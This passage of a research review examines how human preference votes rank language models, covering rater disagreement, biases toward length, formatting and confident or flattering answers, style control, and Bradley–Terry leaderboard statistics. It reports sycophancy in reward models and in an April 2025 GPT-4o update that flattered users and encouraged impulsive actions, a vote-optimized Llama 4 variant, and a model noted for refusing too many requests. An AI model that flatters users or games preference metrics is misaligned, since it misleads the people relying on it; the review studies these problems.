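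Participants could see only the swapped answer while they wrote. If the coding is right (language models did most of it, with a manual check), the 69 who described the original must have done so from memory. So in at least a third of the swaps, participants remembered something about their first choice even though the page contradicted it, which is hard to reconcile with all these votes being arbitrary.

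The 42 justifications that matched the swapped answer are more troubling. One participant chose an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" when shown it instead, even though it had factual errors. Organisers who collect written or spoken reasons with each vote, as Wang and colleagues and *PARIKSHA* did, can't assume that those reasons produced the vote.

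The answers in each pair were probably hard to choose between, too, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. They may therefore have had little reason to remember which answer they had picked. People might catch more swaps when one answer is clearly better, but the experiment did not measure how strongly participants preferred the answers they chose.

Most importantly, the swap came after the vote, so the experiment did not test whether the vote itself was stable. Wu could test this by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future research. If the first choices were arbitrary, about half of the second choices would match them. Earlier experiments found that swapping people's choices of faces influenced their later choices, but this shows that preferences can shift, not that the original ones were arbitrary.

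In one sense, raters construct every preference of this kind, because nobody has an opinion about two texts before reading them. They will still vote consistently if they always value the same things, such as accuracy and brevity, but not if they weigh whatever comes to mind first. In Ghafouri's data, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

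People's general wishes for AI seem to last. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 people (92%) said that a description of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences, though they reread it before answering, which made it easy to agree. People with stable wishes could still vote inconsistently, because they have to judge afresh how well each answer meets those wishes.

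### Lasting differences in what people want

The most detailed evidence for taste as a cause of disagreement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined why raters disagreed on the divisive pairs they had found, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. In HelpSteer2, they counted a preference as significant if a rater's scores for the two answers differed by more than one point.

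The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example of what divided raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself and the other played the part | 20% | 22% |
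| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
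| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Different ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Individual raters often disagree about how much detail they want, though on average they may lean towards longer answers. Errors played a part in only 14% and 24% of the pairs, and the researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences. The mix of causes depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals divided its raters much more often than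 those in the other dataset.

To check the categories, three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset. Although they study disagreement, they agreed only moderately on its causes. When only identical lists of causes counted as a match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping lists, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62.

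The larger problem is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and votes. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is a plausible reason for a split, but only a retest could show that one rater reliably prefers short answers and the other long ones. The same rater might choose differently on another day. The error figures could also be too low, because the researchers could count only the mistakes they spotted, or too high, because two raters who see the same mistake may disagree about how much it matters, which is closer to taste.

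The study therefore shows that raters usually had a reasonable basis for disagreeing. It is good evidence that not every minority vote is a mistake, but weaker evidence that three quarters or more of the disagreement reflects stable personal tastes.

### What more votes can and can't repair

Extra votes help most when raters make errors independently. If each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 93% of the time and the majority of five 97%. Extra votes also average out instability, as long as raters have a real preference that their choices vary around. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which had people compare ways of placing advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly split the votes into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The reliability was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them, where 1 is perfect.

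Reward models can tolerate some random error in the same way. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the votes in a training set, a small reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank faster, halving when about 16% of the votes were wrong. A larger model's gap halved when about 33% were wrong.

More votes don't correct a shared error, like the unchecked interest sum, or remove a difference of taste. If 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% the other, a thousand votes will measure that split precisely, but the minority will still get the answer it likes less.

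Instability may also bias results in one direction. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how robots should act in social settings, had participants repeat 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gave more weight to those who answered consistently. This reduces noise with little extra work, but it changes the result if inconsistent people hold different views. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

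A standard reward model cannot represent these distinctions. It gives each answer one score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability, say 75%, that a rater will prefer the first answer. That could mean everyone leans mildly towards it, or three quarters of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the other. Many developers discard even this information by training only on the majority verdict.

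Zhang and colleagues tested how such models score pairs of answers that divide raters. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. On the most sharply divided pairs, the gap was 1.34. The model thus favored one answer nearly as strongly when people wanted opposite things as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem. This may be acceptable for a ranking of average popularity, but a language model trained on such scores learns to give the answers that one side prefers.

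As an alternative, the researchers trained a model to predict each answer's average score and how much opinions of it would vary. The model uses these to calculate the chance of each possible vote, from a tie to a strong preference. Training adjusts those chances to match how the raters split. The model picked winners about as accurately as the standard models, at 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, and was somewhat better at identifying divisive pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.615 and 0.582, while the standard models scored between 0.400 and 0.494. These scores are still modest, and some of those pairs may have divided raters because they were hard to judge.

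Language models used as judges have the same problem. One judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where people agreed on the winner, and in 73.8% of those where people disagreed. Training a judge to reason may not help. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with conventional ones on items that human raters had disagreed about, including chatbot answers, hate speech and emotional posts. The reasoning models were better at predicting how much the raters disagreed in only 18% of the matched tests.

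## Which features other than quality sway raters?

Extra votes can't correct biases that most raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. To find these biases, researchers search existing votes for features that winning answers have in common, or change one feature of an answer and ask people to choose between the versions. Many also test language models used as judges (LLM judges), but these have biases of their own, so a bias in an LLM judge is not evidence of the same bias in people.

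### Length

Readers may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for this in PRISM, whose participants scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, a stronger link than for any other feature they measured. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual, though that link was weak and the study did not check the facts. The median answer had only 57 words, so extra length could often add something useful. When both answers came from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

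In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the length of the answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, in about 100 or 50 words. Some answers contained deliberate factual errors or the mistakes of an English learner. 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in both orders, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, in which a gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

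| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowdworkers' ratings imply that they would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, whereas experts would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time. When both answers were correct, the experts favored length about as much as the crowdworkers did. The experts' ratings are rough because they come from 200 comparisons spread across 12 kinds of answer. Preferring a correct answer of 100 words to one of 50 may also be sensible, since the longer answer usually contains more information.

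More recent votes suggest that extra length helps less when answers are already long. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were longer.

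Models trained on votes can favor such features more strongly than people do. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues reported that longer answers tended to win in datasets used to train reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, exaggerating a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer the answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made a reward model more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

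### Headings, lists and bold text

Formatting lets a reader see an answer's structure before reading it and can make an ordinary answer look organised. In the French data, answers with more bold text, headings and lists won more often, but the strength of each association depends on what else the analysis includes. The table shows how the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

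| Feature | On its own | With other formatting included | With length and language included too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

For two equally popular models, 11% higher odds would raise a win rate only from 50% to 52.6%. The estimates shrink across the table because answers with bold text usually also have headings, lists and more words, so an estimate for one feature alone includes effects of the others.

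People also seem to like lists when little else differs. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment, reward models strongly favoured the list version and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, fewer than for any other feature. In a sample of training data, formatted answers beat unformatted ones 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat those as human choices, but Wang and colleagues say the source, Skywork-Preference, mixes data labelled by people with data labelled by language models.

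The effect of formatting may also differ between reasoning and language tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues found that code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold text was associated with higher odds on both, by 28.1% for coding and 15.1% for writing. This breakdown is tentative because simple keyword rules sorted the prompts and left about a third of them unclassified. If the pattern holds, a model that formats everything like technical documentation would gain votes on coding requests but lose some on writing requests.

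Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single message, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after more than one. Voters may rely on visible cues until they know more about each model. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference may also arise because those who do have different requests or read more closely.

### Confident tone and fluent errors

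Raters can notice an answer's tone more easily than they can check its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

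Confidence also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall scores on a 1-to-5 scale. This figure is harder to interpret, because good answers may sound more confident. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters marked refusals down heavily. The result for factual errors is stronger evidence of bias, since it excludes refusals and can be compared with the researchers' own checks.

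A friendly tone may also help. Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of answers on Arena (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, April 2025). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. The link between tone and winning became small once the analysis accounted for length and formatting.

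Fluent writing can similarly keep raters from penalizing false statements. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers rated fluent answers with major factual errors about as highly as correct answers in poor English. One false answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Experts would have chosen the correct but ungrammatical answer 78% of the time. The LLM judges GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred the fluent false one, so this weakness isn't specific to people.

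Many of the crowdworkers may have barely read the answers. Their ratings were bunched together, and their verdicts agreed with the experts' hardly more than by chance (kappa 0.08). Random voting pulls every rating towards the middle, but it wouldn't by itself rank long false answers above short correct ones.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because agreement is pleasant or because the user is right. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of the human vote, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6%. Truthful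 answers also did better than untruthful ones.

In a second test, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake and one that corrected and explained it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The paper's finding that agreeable answers beat brief corrections 95% of the time comes from a model trained to predict preferences, not from people.

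Newer evidence suggests that much of the preference for agreement is reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets of human votes agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer won minus how often the less agreeable one won, in percentage points.

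| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena's figure of +23.4 is the most worrying, because the more agreeable answer won far more often even though these users were wrong. The figure may be imprecise, since the paper reports any group with more than 100 pairs. The other two datasets show no similar effect. Community Alignment used raters from five countries to capture a variety of values, and its instructions may have encouraged them to judge more carefully.

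Flattery may sway raters most when they are the ones being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who received sycophantic answers rated the answers' quality 0.375 points higher (standard error 0.093) and were more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship at issue. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other work in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased.

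By contrast, the raters in the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues read flattery aimed at someone else. They chose the flattering version only about half the time, while LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. This fits the idea that flattery sways people less when they aren't its target. But the rewrites were also crude, with lines like "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and might not sway even the person being flattered.

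### Position on the screen

A hurried rater might favour the first answer because it sets the standard for the second, or the second because it is fresher in memory. Any such bias seems to be small in large sets of human votes. On Compar:IA, the first model won 49.94% of the decisive votes (margin of error about 0.25 percentage points). The paper notes that this fits the balanced way the dataset was put together, so it may be weaker evidence about voters than it appears. The near-zero average in the data from Wang and colleagues also suggests that the bias is small.

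An average can hide position biases that cancel out. If half the raters favour the left answer and half favour the right, neither position gains, but the votes become noisier. Smaller studies also give less clear results. In Wu and Aji's study, the experts favoured the second answer and both LLM judges favoured the first. The paper describes its crowdworkers as almost unbiased in one place and as clearly preferring the first answer in another. Shuffling the order corrects for all these biases but not for the effects of length or tone, because those stay with the answer wherever it appears.

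### How style control works

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. Arena introduced it in August 2024, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. (LMSYS was the research group behind the site.) It adds the differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + sum of (coefficient × style difference)

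For every pair of answers, the analysts count the tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, lists and bold passages. They turn each count into a relative difference:

style difference = (A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count)

Because of the division, a 20-token gap counts much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (−0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (−0.33). The analysts then put all the differences on a common scale.

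Next, they fit a logistic regression, which finds the model scores and style coefficients that together best predict the votes. The regression can separate the effects of model and style because the same two models are compared many times, and neither always writes the longer answer. Finally, they rank the models by their scores alone, as if every style difference were zero.

| Feature | Formatting only, 2024 | Length and formatting, 2024 | With emoji and tone added, 2025 |
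|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two models with equal scores, an answer one standard deviation longer in relative terms would win about 56% of the time. The same increase in lists would give a win rate below 51%. Lists look more important in the first column because that analysis leaves out length, and longer answers tend to have more lists. In the 2025 column, which comes from Chen, Chiang and colleagues, the length coefficient is almost unchanged.

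LMSYS's adjustment for style moved GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, from 6th place to 11th on Arena, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already examined votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It pointed to GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, and also found that Claude refused too many requests. LMSYS's style features don't count refusals, so any advantage from refusing less often remains after the adjustment.

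Turning on style control caused far larger shifts on Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026. GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th, so the default setting determines which model is listed first.

### Does style control remove quality too?

Length and structure can make an answer better. A longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and a heading may help the reader find it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 people, mostly technical users, in which 92% said they judged answers by correctness and 59% by clarity. If a model wins votes by being clearer, adjusting for formatting may remove some of the credit it deserves.

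Existing votes can't show how much of the length effect comes from longer answers being better. Suppose a model's longer answers win because they work through a sum step by step and get it right more often. The regression has a term for length but none for correctness, so it attributes those wins to length. It would produce the same coefficient if voters simply liked long answers. Collecting more votes would not help separate the two explanations. LMSYS makes the same point about its own method, citing worked reasoning as something that could both improve an answer and lengthen it.

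On Compar:IA, adjusting the ranking did not make it agree better with benchmarks that don't rely on votes, which is an indirect test of the adjustment. For 38 models that also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking and 0.703 after adjusting for formatting. Adding length and language to the adjustment lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks tested, but each difference was small enough to be chance. The 38 models did not include GPT-5.3, which made the largest jump on the live ranking. Benchmarks also mostly measure whether a model can solve a problem, so they can't show whether the adjustment removes credit for a clear explanation.

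A randomized experiment can separate the effect of an answer's presentation from the effect of its reasoning. Researchers change only the presentation and randomly assign which version each person sees. If the formatted version wins more votes, better reasoning can't be the cause, because both versions contain the same reasoning. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that an arena do this by randomly removing bold text and headings from some answers.

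It is difficult to change an answer's presentation without also changing its content. The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes close for lists, turning a sentence that names three benefits of exercise into a numbered list of the same three. Their example for length also changes the content. The short answer says that exercise strengthens the heart and reduces stress, while the long one adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A reader could prefer the long answer for the extra information or dislike it for the heavier language.

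Even a perfect experiment would only show that formatting causes raters to prefer an answer. Any gain from bold text is a distortion if the votes are supposed to measure correctness, but if they are supposed to measure usefulness, researchers would also have to test whether readers understand the formatted version better or find what they need sooner. Until someone does that, publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, at least shows how much the adjustment changes the rankings.

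### Two cases from April 2025

These biases matter more once developers start optimizing for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that relying on a single ranking encourages companies to fit their models to it without otherwise improving them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it released for download. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its rules.

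The customized model ranked second, but news reports that month put the released version at around 32nd after Arena added it. The customized version also fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for style and tone, which suggests that presentation accounted for part of its success. Voters may have enjoyed its answers more, so they weren't necessarily mistaken. But a developer who chose the model based on its ranking would have downloaded a different version from the one people had voted for.

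In the second case, which affected ordinary users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

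Before the release, small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have caught the problem, because the model was flattering the same people who rated it. A thumbs-up also records how an answer feels at the time rather than the results of acting on it. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

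## How do votes become a win rate or a ranking?

Calculating a win rate between two models only takes counting. If model A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 20 and the other 40 are ties, A's win rate is 60% when each tie counts as half a win. With many models, averaging win rates can mislead. A model that meets only weak rivals can win 80% of its comparisons and still be worse than one that wins 55% against strong rivals. Comparing every pair equally often would solve this, but the votes Arena released in 2025 cover 53 models, which make 1,378 pairs.

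### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model handles uneven match-ups by taking each opponent's strength into account. Chiang and colleagues use this formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Leaderboards usually stretch the scores onto the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. The formula then becomes:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

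| A's lead in points | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 20-point lead on a leaderboard is small, because voters would still prefer the lower-rated model about 47 times in 100. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Arena therefore had to choose a reference point, and for a time it set the rating of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114.

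A computer can find the scores by starting with a guess and correcting it. Each vote changes a model's score in proportion to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the model's predicted chance of winning. A model with a 64% predicted chance gains 0.36 units for a win and drops 0.64 for a loss. The scores settle when each model's gains and losses cancel out, and at that point they make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

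The model also predicts the results of matchups that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the time, even if no voter has ever compared A and C. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but the prediction is accurate only if rating gaps do add up in this way.

### Sampling error

A win rate from a limited number of votes will differ from the one that unlimited votes would give. For independent votes without ties, the usual 95% margin of error is:

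margin = 1.96 × √(win rate × (1 − win rate) ÷ number of votes)

When a win rate is near 50%, an organiser needs about 2,400 votes for a margin of error of two percentage points, and four times as many, about 9,600, to halve it. Cohere's 800 samples per run give a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. On the Elo scale, two percentage points around 50% correspond to about 14 rating points, so 2,400 direct comparisons aren't enough to distinguish two models that are 10 rating points apart. A lead of five rating points means a win rate of 50.7%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take roughly 18,500 direct comparisons.

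These figures understate the uncertainty when the same people vote repeatedly. Suppose 24 raters cast 100 votes each, and votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 because some raters lean towards one model's style. The variance of the win rate is then about six times as large as it would be for independent votes (1 + 99 × 0.05). The 2,400 votes carry as much information as about 400 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from two percentage points to nearly five.

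Arena's ranks can account for this uncertainty. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Two models with overlapping intervals of 1,390 to 1,410 and 1,385 to 1,405 share first place if no other model's interval lies entirely above either one.

A narrow interval can be centred on the wrong value if raters share a bias. Suppose two models are equally good at what the comparison is meant to measure, but one uses more bold text, which raises its win rate to 53%. With 600 votes, the interval runs from 49% to 57% and includes the correct value of 50%, but with 10,000 votes it runs from 52% to 54% and excludes it. The formula for the margin doesn't account for bias, so the extra votes make the organiser more confident in a false conclusion.

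### What a single score assumes

Giving each model one score assumes that a single scale of quality holds for all raters and prompts. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank three models from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, so it wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing.

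Chiang and colleagues point out that confidence intervals can be calculated so that they remain valid even when the formula fits the votes badly. Such an interval describes uncertainty about the best-fitting single score, so it can be very narrow even if no single score describes the votes well.

Different kinds of prompts cause the same problem as different groups of raters. Take a model that wins 70% of comparisons on mathematics and 45% on writing. Its overall win rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the organiser includes:

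| Share of mathematics prompts | Calculation | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 45% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 45% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 45% | 47.5% |

The model beats its rival in the first row and loses to it in the last, although the answers and the raters' preferences are the same in both. The change is about 35 points on the Elo scale. With 2,400 votes in each case, the win rate would be statistically significantly above 50% in the first row and below it in the last. OpenAI avoided this problem with o1-preview by publishing a separate result for each domain. A single overall win rate would have depended on how many prompts the trainers saw from each domain.

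### What people ask on Arena

Arena's mix of prompts depends on what its visitors choose to ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. Voters chose the first model 35.8% of the time and the second 36.7%, and declared a tie or marked both answers as bad 27.5% of the time.

To see what people had asked, the researchers had a language model describe each prompt in a few words, then grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters under eight broad headings, with corrections by hand. Software and programming made up about 30% of the prompts. Arena itself tagged 8,035 prompts, about 6%, as mathematics. A model that is good at coding therefore has far more chances to benefit from that skill on Arena than one that is good at mathematics. Someone who wants help with letters to customers has little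 reason to weight topics this way, and the researchers found that the rankings for some topics differ considerably from the overall ranking. They built an interface that lets people choose and weight the topics they care about and see how the ranking changes.

The release also contains more than 1,000 prompts that are only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign of arbitrary choice. In the whole dataset, 72.5% of votes named a winner. Some people may have preferred a warmer or shorter hello, but such a vote seems to show little about a model's usefulness. Greetings are under 1% of the data, and purely random votes mostly pull scores closer together, so the greetings should have little effect on the ranking.

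Votes can also come from repeated prompts. Users asked 205 times, with small changes of wording, how many r's are in "strawberry". A developer who fixed this one mistake would gain every time somebody asked the question, so the 205 votes are much closer to one test repeated many times than to 205 separate tests.

### What a draw means

Two equally good models should presumably tie more often than two unequal ones. Arena's scoring uses a version of this idea by counting a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their scores together. In the example of 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, half credit gives a 60% win rate and a lead of about 70 points, while dropping the ties gives 67% and about 120 points.

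In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what draws indicate in three sets of Arena votes, on text, web search and images. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each set. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 text prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. It hardly mattered how close the two models' ratings were. Even among the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

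This makes sense for a question like the capital of France, which almost any model answers correctly in almost the same words. The greetings are just as easy but have no single correct reply, which may be why voters rarely called them a draw. Prompts graded most subjective were more likely than others to produce a winner. The researchers suggest that creative work may provoke stronger reactions.

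In a second test, they went through the votes in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings so far. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made the predictions slightly more accurate, by about 1% in relative terms for Bradley–Terry and 3% for Elo. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The gains are small, but if draws were good evidence that two models are equal, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

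The result is limited because a language model graded the prompts and because Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, which leaves fewer very uneven battles that could show a link with ratings. Still, a site with many easy prompts will probably collect more draws, and giving each model half credit for a draw will then make the models look closer together than they would on harder questions.

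### How a few votes can change the leader

Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changes which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies those votes with a method that estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. The researchers then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores to confirm that the order had changed. The table shows how many removals were enough to swap first and second place in several datasets.

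| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Both Arena votes were upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview, then ranked second, lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. A loss lowers a model's score in proportion to its expected chance of winning, so losing to a model it should beat 95% of the time lowers the score almost twice as much as losing to an equal opponent. Removing those two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place.

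A worst-case search like this doesn't show how often a ranking would change by chance. Deleting two votes at random would almost never remove those two upsets. The top two models were also nearly level, so it is reasonable to conclude that Arena's votes could not establish which was better. Ranks based on confidence intervals are meant to reflect this uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues found cases in which even these ranks had one model alone in first place, and removing a few votes ended its sole lead.

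A ranking can be fragile even when the judging is good. In basketball, the score decides every game, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games makes the top two teams swap places. Huang and colleagues credit the more stable MT-bench ranking to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But that test had only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. A wider gap between GPT-4 and its nearest rival, Claude-v1, could therefore explain some of the difference.

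Fragile rankings become a practical problem when someone wants to manipulate them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. They also cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### The dispute over private testing

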